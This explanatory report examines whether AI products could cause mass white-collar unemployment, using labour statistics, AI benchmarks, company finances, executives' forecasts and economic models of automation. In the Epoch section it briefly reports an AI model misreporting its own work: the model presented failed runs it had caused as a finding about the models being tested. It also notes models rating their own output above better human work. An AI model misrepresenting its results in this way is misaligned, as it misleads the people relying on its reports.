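# AI companies, the prospect of mass unemployment, and public trust

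## What is mass unemployment, and where do jobs stand now?

Mass unemployment means that a large share of the people who want paid work cannot find it for a long time. The usual example is the Great Depression of the 1930s. The phrase has come back into use because of artificial intelligence. A few AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, sell general-purpose models that write, program, do research and analyse documents, which is what many office workers do all day. Some AI leaders have predicted unemployment of 10 to 20%.

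Could these products reduce employers' need for workers, especially office workers, enough to cause mass unemployment? And how does that prospect affect public trust in the companies selling them? Trust can suffer even if mass unemployment never happens, because people can resent a company for losses they only expect.

As of early December 2026, national statistics show no mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate is 4.0%, lower than a year ago. But employers are adding few jobs, and pay is rising more slowly than prices. The headline rate would also be slow to reflect some of the ways AI could hurt workers.

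### The basic terms

Labour demand is the number of workers employers want to hire at a given wage. AI might reduce it, but that need not produce unemployment. Employers may instead keep their staff and pay them less, cut hours, or leave posts empty when people retire.

Unemployment has a narrower meaning in official statistics than in ordinary speech. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, counts people as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for a job and had actively looked for one in the previous four weeks. People on temporary layoff who expect to be recalled count even if they haven't looked. Receiving unemployment benefit makes no difference. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labour force, which is the employed plus the unemployed.

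Everyone else aged 16 or over, including pensioners, students and people who have given up looking for work, is outside the labour force. The participation rate, which is the share of adults in the labour force, was 61.9% in October 2026. The employment-population ratio, which is the share of adults with a job, was 59.3%. An advantage of this ratio is that it doesn't change when unemployed people stop looking for work.

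White-collar work means office, professional, technical and administrative jobs done mostly with information. The bureau has no such category, but the closest match is management, professional and related occupations (73.8 million people in October 2026) plus office and administrative support (16.2 million). Together that is 90 million people, or 55% of everyone employed. This is an overcount because it includes nurses, teachers and others who work largely in person. Unemployment is lower among managers and professionals (2.1%) and office support workers (3.7%) than in service occupations such as cooking and cleaning (5.5%).

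Those occupational rates omit people looking for their first job, a gap that matters for AI. The bureau's occupational counts add up to about 5.9 million unemployed people, while its total on the same basis is 6.7 million. The difference is almost exactly the number of first-time job seekers, who have no previous occupation to be counted under. A graduate who cannot get a first office job is therefore missing from the white-collar figure.

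AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do, or is already being used for. Researchers usually make these estimates by splitting an occupation into tasks and scoring each one. A high score does not mean jobs will disappear. If AI can do half of an accountant's tasks, employers may want fewer accountants, or the same number doing more work.

### What counts as "mass"

Mass unemployment has no official threshold. People who use the term have a few episodes in mind, mostly American ones. US unemployment rose from 3.3% in 1929 to 25.2% in 1933, according to the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank. The encyclopedia entry *Unemployment, Levels of* puts the number out of work in 1933 at thirteen million. The unemployment rate was still 17.2% in 1939 and did not fall to 1.9% until 1943, during World War II.

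Even this benchmark depends on who is counted as unemployed. The economist Darby pointed out in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* that the standard figures from 1933 on treat people on federal work-relief programmes as unemployed, although the government was employing them. Counting them as employed lowers the rate by 4 to 7 percentage points for 1934 to 1941. So "a quarter of the workforce" is best read as the high end for the Depression. The same issue would return if governments responded to AI job losses with public jobs, since people in those jobs would count as employed under today's rules.

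Most working Americans have lived through two later peaks in unemployment. The rate reached 10.0% in October 2009, after the financial crisis, and 14.8% in April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. Most of the people who lost work in spring 2020 were on temporary layoff, and the rate was back below 7% by October. By contrast, the rate stayed above 8% from February 2009 until August 2012, and by the end of that period more than 40% of unemployed people had been looking for work for over six months, according to the Richmond Fed. The worry about AI is that lost jobs will not come back, so 2009 is the closer comparison.

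Whether a 10% unemployment rate is a crisis depends on the country. Spain's annual rate was in double digits every year from 2008 to 2024, and in 2013 it was above 25%, as was Greece's. Britain and the euro area, which use essentially the same definition of unemployment as the United States, had rates of about 5% and a little over 6% in late 2025. An AI shock would be marked by a large rise from a country's starting rate, lasting for years. For the United States, which starts from 4%, a sustained rate of 10% or more seems a reasonable threshold for "mass" unemployment.

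### The November 2026 figures

The US jobs report for November came out on 4 December 2026. It is based on two surveys that often give conflicting results. The household survey covers about 60,000 households and is used to calculate the unemployment rate. The establishment survey collects payroll counts from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies.

The US unemployment rate, measured by a survey of households, was 4.0% in November 2026, or 6.9 million people, down from 4.5% and 7.8 million a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, Newsweek). Payrolls, measured by a separate survey of employers, fell by 6,000, while analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also cut 78,000 jobs from its earlier estimates for September and October (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped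 to 4%*).

Hourly pay rose 3.0% over the year, the slowest pace since May 2021. Inflation was 3.7% according to Rainey and "near 4 percent" according to Carbonaro. With inflation at 3.7%, average hourly pay bought about 0.7% less than a year before.

The payroll figure looks worse than it is, because the bureau's margin of error for a monthly change is plus or minus 122,000 at 90% confidence. The reported loss of 6,000 jobs is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000, a range that includes the gain of 90,000 analysts expected. The month's fall in the unemployment rate, from 4.14% to 4.03%, is also well within the margin of error. The half-point fall over the year is less likely to be noise.

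The report contains very little clear evidence that AI is either adding or cutting jobs. By October, professional and business services, a sector with many white-collar workers, had added 269,000 jobs since a low point a year earlier. Insurance, which is also largely office work, has lost jobs for thirteen months in a row. Manufacturing added workers, which Rainey attributes partly to investment in AI.

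### Why unemployment can fall while hiring stalls

The November numbers look contradictory, and economists disagree about them. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", saying that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and said the country was stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation. Gould wrote in *A weakening labor market*, for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on low- and middle-income workers, that unemployment had fallen for the "wrong" reasons, because workers had left the labour force.

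Gould's point is correct as arithmetic, because the unemployment rate falls when unemployed people stop looking for work as well as when they find jobs. In November the number of unemployed people fell by nearly 200,000, but the labour force shrank by 178,000, so the number of people with jobs hardly changed.

Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, thinks one month of this is not a trend, and has the stronger case. Among people of prime working age, the share with a job was unchanged at 80.7%, and mass discouragement would have lowered it. Berger argues that the supply of workers is growing slowly, so the United States now needs far fewer new jobs than it used to. Bill Adams of Fifth Third Commercial Bank, whom Carbonaro quotes, makes the same point and attributes the slow growth to an ageing workforce and weaker immigration.

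On the best available series, the labour force grew by about 337,000 over the past year, or 28,000 a month. With 96% of the labour force in work, about 27,000 new jobs a month would have held the unemployment rate steady. This estimate is rough, since the two surveys count jobs somewhat differently. The year before, when the labour force grew by more than a million, it would have taken at least 80,000 a month. Payrolls rose by an average of 47,000 a month in the three months to November. That pace is now enough to lower unemployment slowly, though it would have raised it two years ago.

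The fall of a million in the labour force over the year, reported by Rainey and others, is almost certainly an artefact of how the Bureau of Labor Statistics updates its data. A real fall of that size would make the low unemployment rate look much more suspicious. Each January the bureau adopts new population estimates without revising earlier months. *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) reports that this year's update cut the measured labour force by 1.4 million and left the unemployment rate unchanged. Without that change, the labour force grew slightly over the year.

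Payroll growth alone cannot show whether AI is reducing demand for labour, because hiring also slows when there are fewer new workers. If employers were competing for scarce workers, pay should be rising quickly, and it is not. This somewhat supports the view that demand is falling, though it is not evidence that AI is the cause.

### The scale of 10% and 20%

Dividing 6.9 million by 4.0% gives a labour force of about 172 million, but both numbers are rounded. Subtracting November's drop from the published October figure of 170.7 million gives a more exact 170.5 million, which is the base for the benchmarks below.

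| Unemployment rate | Point of comparison | People unemployed today at that rate | Increase from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | November 2026 | 7 million | – |
| 10% | October 2009; low end of AI leaders' predictions | 17 million | 10 million |
| 14.8% | April 2020 | 25 million | 18 million |
| 20% | High end of AI leaders' predictions | 34 million | 27 million |
| 25.2% | 1933 | 43 million | 36 million |

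If the whole increase in unemployment came from the 90 million jobs in management, professional and office-support occupations, a 10% unemployment rate would mean that about one in nine of those workers had lost a job and not found another of any kind. A 20% rate would mean three in ten. These figures count only people who remain out of work, so far more could lose jobs along the way.

### What the unemployment rate leaves out

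The unemployment rate could also stay well below 10% while many people were worse off. In October 2026, 6.0 million Americans wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, because they had not looked in the previous four weeks or could not start one. Only 448,000 of them were "discouraged workers", the official term for people who have stopped looking because they believe there is no work for them.

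Another 4.8 million were working part time because their hours had been cut or they could not find a full-time job. That number had risen by 339,000 in a month. A broader bureau measure, U-6, includes the unemployed, these part-timers, and people who have looked for work in the past year but not in the past month. It was 7.9% in October, nearly double the headline rate.

The unemployment rate also doesn't measure whether people's jobs have gotten worse. Anyone who did any paid work in the survey week, or worked in their own business, counts as employed. That includes a freelance translator who loses all but one of her clients to AI and a laid-off analyst who takes a shop job at half the pay.

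How long people stay unemployed is also useful to know, but it can mislead. The median spell of unemployment reached 12.2 weeks in November, a five-year high. Berger calls this a false signal because the number of people out of work for less than 15 weeks has fallen, so those who remain have on average been looking for longer. Berger is right about the median, but the number of longer-term unemployed has not changed, so they have not benefited from the past year's improvement.

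Suppose ten million white-collar workers lost their jobs and none found another. If all of them kept looking, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.0% to 9.9%. If four million stopped looking because they gave up, retired early or went back to college, it would reach only 7.7%. The employment-population ratio would fall from 59.3% to about 55.7% in both cases, so it is the better measure of this kind of shock. If all ten million instead quickly found worse-paid work, neither measure would change, and the damage would appear only in pay data.

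## What is the case that AI companies are cutting demand for white-collar workers?

People who expect AI to shrink white-collar employment argue that AI companies sell software that does whole pieces of office work, and that each new model can do more of them. Customers spend tens of billions of dollars a year on this software, and saving wages is one obvious reason to buy it. They also point to the AI companies themselves, which use their own products heavily and take in millions of dollars a year per employee. Several of these companies' leaders say large job losses are coming.

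Most of this is true, but the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because automating tasks doesn't always reduce the number of jobs. Much also depends on how good the software is, what customers use it for, and why chief executives say what they say.

### What the software can do

An AI agent is a model that operates other software by itself. It opens files, clicks, types and runs programs for minutes or hours until it has a result. OpenAI markets its GPT-6 Astra model for filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars, which make up a good part of many office-support jobs. OpenAI also reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

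The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale Labs built it from 240 real freelance projects, including floor plans, animated adverts, data analysis and web apps. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork supplied the projects, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good.

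In October 2025 the best agent managed 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had managed 38, or 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic published a score of 41.3%, or 99 projects, for Fable 5.2, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. The top score has doubled about every three months for a year. It can double only once more, to about 83%, because a second doubling would exceed 100%.

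The best model still fails on most of the projects, and some of the failures are hard to spot. The Center for AI Safety describes a bathroom redesign in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed the problem. The projects also come with a written brief and a clear end point, unlike much staff work.

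Price matters too. 新智元 puts the total value of the projects at a little over $144,000, or about $600 each, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each attempt. A buyer who tried it on all 240 projects might have spent $36,000 to get 38 usable results, or up to $950 each, which is more than the freelancers charged. With 99 usable results and the same spending cap, the cost drops to about $360 each. Neither figure includes the time needed to check the work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2.

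OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, offers some evidence about what happens to freelancers when clients have these tools. It found that demand was shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This is a reason to doubt that better agents simply mean less paid work. But OpenAI has an interest in the answer, and AI-related projects could grow while other work declines.

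Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test closer to a staff job. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own daily work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a human had submitted it.

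The mistakes would worry a manager. In a pilot experiment, Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a graph so crowded that it was hard to read.

Epoch published a second round in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they rated their own output above better human work.

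Epoch's results are the best reply to the claim that AI can already replace office staff, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, for two reasons. First, Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving out tasks AI can do makes it unsurprising that AI can do none of the rest. Second, employers can cut staff without fully automating any job. If AI gets a report 80% of the way and an analyst needs two hours to fix it instead of a day to write it, one or two analysts might be able to do the work of four. Epoch's scores don't measure how long the fixing takes, which is what matters for labour demand.

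### What the revenue implies

Anthropic's finances became public when it filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Its revenue has grown very fast, from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to an expected $10.9 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, based on an amended filing of 2 November.

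At that pace Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year. If all of it came from employers replacing paid work, and they paid Anthropic 20 cents for every dollar of wages they saved, they would be saving $340 billion a year. That is a little under 3% of US wages and salaries, which total more than $12 trillion.

The 20 cents is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The table below uses $12 trillion for total wages and the roughly 164 million people now employed.

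| Customers pay, per dollar of wages saved | Wages saved per year | Share of US wages | Equivalent number of average-paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $680 billion | 5.7% | 9 million |
| 20 cents | $340 billion | 2.8% | 5 million |
| 50 cents | $136 billion | 1.1% | 2 million |
| $1 | $68 billion | 0.6% | 1 million |

The Remote Labor Index provides a rough check on the price. A cap of $150 for a project worth $600 is 25% of the project's value, before counting failed attempts.

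For any given price, these figures are upper bounds on the US wages that Anthropic's sales could be replacing. Some of its customers are abroad, so the wages they save are not American. Some are individual subscribers with no staff to replace. Many employers buy AI to do things they would never have paid a person to do, such as reading every customer complaint instead of a sample. When AI does save an employee's time, the employer may give that person other work.

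The calculation also leaves out every other AI company. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion during 2025, and it is surely higher now. Adding just that $20 billion would raise the estimate at 20 cents from 2.8% to 3.7% of US wages.

For US unemployment to reach 10%, about ten million more people would have to be out of work. At average pay, they earn about $750 billion a year. If AI companies received 20 cents for each dollar of wages they replaced, replacing these workers would bring in about $150 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue alone is nearly half that. So the industry is already big enough for AI to have put several million Americans out of work, if most of its revenue came from replacing them. But US unemployment has fallen over the past year, so either most of the revenue comes from something else,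 or nearly all the people replaced have found other jobs or left the labour force. The first explanation seems more likely to explain most of the difference, though the revenue figures aren't enough to establish this.

People who expect large job losses put more weight on AI companies' future revenue than on their current revenue. Anthropic's amended filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the current rate. Counts from the October filing were lower. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) attached a "$441 billion asterisk" to the business. On any of these counts, Anthropic expects to sell several times as much AI as it does now.

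Before the share sale, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would probably tell investors its potential market was worth over $30 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*). That is two and a half times the US wage bill and far more than the world spends on software. A market that size only makes sense if AI does a large share of the work people now do worldwide, or a great deal of work that nobody does yet.

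Investors have learned to discount figures like this. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market when it went public in 2019, and its revenue is now around 1% of that. Spending commitments are better evidence because they bind the company, but they reflect Anthropic's expectations, which may be wrong. Its revenue growth has already slowed, from over 100% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At that rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

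### How many people AI companies employ

If AI lets a business run with far fewer people, AI companies should be among the first to show it. Anthropic reached revenue of about $30 billion a year with roughly 5,000 employees, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a news digest. Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue passed that level. Anthropic's revenue per employee was therefore about $6 million, compared with a little under $1 million for Google. The Anthropic headcount is a rough, second-hand figure, but even if the true number were twice as high, its revenue per employee would be about $3 million, still more than three times Google's.

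AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. According to *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its coding agents log 3.1 workdays for every workday its human staff put in. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, and OpenAI wanted no more research than before, it would need only about a quarter of its human effort. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and says the company's filing warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic most wants to automate the work of its own researchers, who are among the best-paid white-collar workers in the world.

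These companies have nevertheless been hiring. Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now employs thousands. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2026 that the company planned to slow its hiring sharply because AI would let it do more with fewer people. Two months later the Financial Times reported that it planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. OpenAI described its 3.1 agent workdays as a way of speeding up research. It wants much more research than its staff could do alone, so saving labour on each project doesn't mean it needs fewer people. The issue of *The Epoch Brief* that announced Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do its staff's jobs also advertised new openings in research and design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

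Fast-growing companies are a poor guide to the rest of the economy, though. An insurer or a law firm whose sales grow by 3% a year has much less room to turn saved labour into extra output. Revenue per employee is also misleading for a company like Anthropic, because so much of the revenue goes to suppliers. Anthropic made a small operating loss in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on the cost of short-term computing contracts. Chip factories, data centres and power plants also employ people, but few in office jobs.

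### What the companies' leaders have said

The most famous forecast came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in an interview that the news site Axios published on 28 May 2025. Axios paraphrased him as saying that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest.

Later accounts often drop these details. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, says Amodei forecast the possible loss of "half of white-collar jobs" and an unemployment rate of 20%. Leaving out "entry-level" greatly enlarges the forecast. Half of America's roughly 90 million white-collar jobs is 45 million, and if nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would be about 30%.

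The original forecast also has a problem at its upper end. For the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs to raise unemployment to 10%, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs, or a little over a fifth of all white-collar jobs, which is plausible. Raising it to 20% would require about 54 million, or 60% of white-collar jobs, and that many can't be entry-level. A 20% rate would therefore also require heavy losses among experienced staff, or a wider slump.

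Amodei repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks displaced workers may not eventually find other jobs, as they have in the past, because AI is improving faster than people can retrain. In his view, AI also affects most kinds of thinking work at once, so a laid-off analyst has few safe office jobs to move into. It is advancing from less skilled to more skilled work, so training for a slightly harder job may only help for a while. When people find something AI does badly, developers can fix it in the next model.

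Epoch's results give that last point some support, since Anthropic's best score on its tasks rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, although the rounds may not be strictly comparable. The best reply is that employers adopt AI much more slowly than developers improve it. SIEPR finds that even among firms that use AI, most limit it to one or two business functions or use it only occasionally. A model that could do half of a firm's junior work has no effect on jobs until the firm reorganises around it, and with earlier technologies that took decades.

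Other leaders disagree about the size and the timing. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks done by lawyers, accountants and other office professionals within 12 to 18 months. That is a bolder claim than Amodei's about what the software will do, but it isn't a forecast of job losses. Altman wrote in June 2025 that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but that the world would get richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they can't afford today. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the same month that the company had seen no evidence of employers replacing entry-level workers on a large scale. In early 2026 Altman also said that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

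Many critics regard the warnings as sales talk, since telling the public that AI will replace half of all junior office staff also tells employers that they can save half of those salaries. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, instead accused Amodei of describing AI as frightening and likely to destroy jobs in order to suggest that only Anthropic should be allowed to build it. Huang also has an interest, because Nvidia benefits when more companies build AI.

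Amodei has said that AI developers have a duty to be honest about what is coming, and that people who dismiss the warnings as hype should ask what happens if they are true. Anthropic's defenders can point out that it is a public benefit corporation, which US law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. This constraint is weak because only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

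The filing for the share sale is a partial test of whether the warnings were mainly a sales pitch. If they were, Anthropic should have been at its most dramatic when it was selling stock. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, found that Anthropic played down AI's dangers in general and tried to sound like a normal company. That counts somewhat against the sales theory, at least for investors, but it also makes the company look less candid in a legal document than in interviews.

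The two explanations are compatible, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will soon do most junior office work has good reason both to warn the public and to build a company that sells AI. The spending commitments are better evidence of sincerity than anything Amodei has said, because Anthropic would struggle to pay them if demand for its agents stopped growing. But a sincere forecaster can be wrong about how quickly employers will change, and AI companies know much less about that than about their own models.

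## When does automating tasks reduce the number of jobs?

Knowing exactly what AI models will be able to do would not be enough to predict how many jobs will be lost. Automation takes work away from people, but it also makes products cheaper, so customers may buy more. It can also make the remaining human work more valuable. Employment falls only when the loss of work outweighs these other effects.

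### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The standard economic model of automation comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale. In this model, a job is a bundle of tasks. An accountant, for example, enters figures, checks them, explains them to clients and decides what to do when something looks wrong. Employers give each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply, and new technology moves some tasks from people to machines.

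When machines take over tasks, employers need fewer workers to produce the same amount, which economists call the displacement effect. But automation also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and have money left over for other things, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. This is the productivity effect. Technology also creates new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect and show that new tasks for people always raise labour demand.

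In the simplest version of the model, total pay equals the value of output multiplied by the share of tasks that people do. Automation therefore lowers labour demand when it reduces that share by a larger percentage than it raises output.

Suppose people do 60 of an economy's 100 equally valuable tasks, and AI takes over three of them. The human share falls from 60 to 57, or by 5%, so output must rise by a little over 5% to keep labour demand level. If AI does the three tasks at half the cost of the workers, output rises by only about 2%, and labour demand falls by about 3%. If AI does them at a tenth of the cost, output rises by 7% and labour demand by about 2%. The break-even point is a little under a fifth of the cost. The previous section's guess that customers pay AI companies 20 cents for every dollar of wages saved would put AI just above that point, so labour demand would fall slightly.

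A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker does the most harm to workers, because it displaces as many people as a much cheaper machine would but makes goods only slightly cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies. This reasoning leaves out new tasks and the investment that higher returns attract, both of which help workers.

History gives some reason to worry about the balance between jobs lost and jobs gained. US employment grew more slowly in the three decades before 2019 than it had earlier, even though today's AI models did not yet exist. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slowdown to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

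### A worked example

The same forces apply to a single occupation. Suppose 100 workers produce reports and AI takes over 40% of the work at negligible cost. Each report now needs 60% as much labour as before. If labour was the only cost and competition forces employers to pass on the saving, the price also falls to 60% of its old level.

The effect on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Sales grow to 0.6^(−e) times their old level, and each report needs 0.6 times as much labour, so employment becomes 100 × 0.6^(1−e). *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) derives the general rule that jobs grow if the elasticity is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

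| Price elasticity (e) | Workers if employers pass on all the savings | Workers if they pass on half | Workers if they keep it all as profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77 | 67 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 60 |
| 2 | 167 | 94 | 60 |

If employers keep all the savings, the price doesn't change, customers buy no more reports, and 40 jobs disappear no matter how sensitive demand is to price. If employers pass on half the savings, some jobs still disappear even when demand is very sensitive to price. The owners may spend or invest their extra profit, which creates work somewhere, but probably not for people who write reports.

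The "half" column also covers a more common situation, in which wages are only half the cost of a report and rent, software and equipment are the rest. The price then falls by only 20% even when employers pass on all the savings, so the elasticity of demand must be about 2.3 for them to keep all 100 workers.

The formula also assumes that wages and customers' incomes stay the same, that AI costs almost nothing, that the elasticity doesn't change as the price falls, and that nobody invents new tasks for the workers. If AI costs more, fewer jobs remain. For example, if it costs 20 cents for each dollar of wages it replaces, the price falls to 68% of its old level, and an elasticity of 1 leaves 88 workers instead of 100.

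Demand is less likely to grow enough to preserve the jobs of many white-collar workers, because their customer is their own employer. Suppose an insurer's claims department makes up 5% of its costs. Cutting that department's labour by 40% lowers the price of insurance by 2% at most. Even if the price elasticity of demand for insurance were 2, customers would buy only 4% more policies, and the department would need about 62 people for every 100 it had before. It would keep more of them only if the insurer wanted more work done on each claim.

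### Cotton and steel

Automation has increased the number of jobs in American cotton mills in some periods and reduced it in others. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, according to Bessen, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Leaving aside trade and changes in working hours, that implies the mills needed more than three times as much labour. The number of jobs grew rapidly over the period.

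Later, productivity kept rising but most of the jobs disappeared. US mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment fell from over 500,000 to 100,000 in the same period. Foreign competition explains some of the losses, particularly since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing employment since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

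Bessen's explanation is that people ran out of uses for more cloth. When cloth was expensive, a lower price let a family buy its first decent set of clothes, then a second, then curtains. By the late twentieth century, most people already had all the cloth they wanted. Bessen estimates that the price elasticity of demand fell from about 2.1 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, and from 3.5 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel. Bessen calls these estimates very rough, and they depend on an assumed curve for how people value different uses of a product. The evidence that jobs grew and then declined is much stronger than the evidence for the exact elasticities.

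In office work, the effect on jobs depends on whether many customers would buy more of a service at a lower price. They probably would for software, and for legal advice, which some people can't afford now. They probably wouldn't for payroll processing or statutory audits, because a company needs only one of each however cheap they become. A service could also move from one group to the other if AI lowers its price far enough.

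Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. In the others, machines took over only some of the work, or the occupation declined for other reasons. This is good evidence about past machines, but Bessen limited the argument to the following ten or twenty years. Once a machine does all of a job, demand for the product no longer helps the people who used to do it. Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) concludes that automation might not cause mass unemployment but could force many workers into new industries and occupations.

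### Bottlenecks

The worked example assumes that AI can take over some tasks without changing the others. But in many jobs the tasks depend on one another. Even a brilliant analysis is worthless if the client doesn't understand it. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this kind of work in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to automation.

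Suppose a job has five tasks, and the value of its output is the five quality scores multiplied together. A worker who divides the day equally scores 1 on each task, so the output is 1. AI then takes over two tasks and does them as well as the worker did, which gives the worker two-thirds more time for each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to time, each of those three scores 1.67, and the output is 1.67 × 1.67 × 1.67, or about 4.6. Even if AI did its two tasks only half as well as the worker, the output would rise by 16%.

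The three tasks left to the worker are the bottleneck, since nothing gets finished without them. They have become more valuable, so the worker's pay can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that AI exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another like this.

The example is too favorable to workers in one respect, since a lawyer who spends two-thirds more time on a client's case will rarely give advice that is two-thirds better. Higher pay per worker also doesn't protect the number of jobs. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that employers still need fewer people if each one produces much more and customers don't want much more. If customers treat a report that is 4.6 times as good as equal to 4.6 ordinary reports, the earlier formula with an elasticity of 0.5 leaves about 46 workers out of 100, compared with 77 without the bottleneck effect.

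In May 2026 Amodei, who had warned of mass white-collar job losses a year earlier, suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, everyone would do the other 10%. Gans accepts in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this could happen, but notes that lawyers might instead have less work to do, so clients would need fewer of them.

Gans also draws on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the expert or the routine part of a job. If software takes over routine bookkeeping, the accounting clerk's remaining work is harder, fewer people can do it, and pay may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the difficult part, more people qualify for what is left, so employment may rise while pay falls.

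Jobs with few tasks are the most vulnerable. Imas gives the example of a firm that could spend $10 million to automate a task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to employ someone to do them. If it is the worker's only remaining task, the firm saves the whole salary. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, even though consultants have much higher AI exposure. Among office jobs, the same reasoning would put transcription or data entry at greater risk than project management.

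Cost also favours partial automation for now. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that for many tasks the last improvements in accuracy are so expensive that firms do best to let AI handle part of the work and pay people to finish it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) points out that every handover between AI and a person also has a cost, so AI is most useful when it can do several neighbouring steps in a row. Small improvements in a model may therefore change nothing until it can reliably do the whole sequence.

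Together, these arguments suggest that an occupation could lose jobs suddenly. Workers may become more productive and better paid for years while AI takes over one task after another, and then lose their jobs when it can do the last one. Rising pay in an occupation exposed to AI is therefore weak evidence that its jobs are safe.

### If AI could do everything

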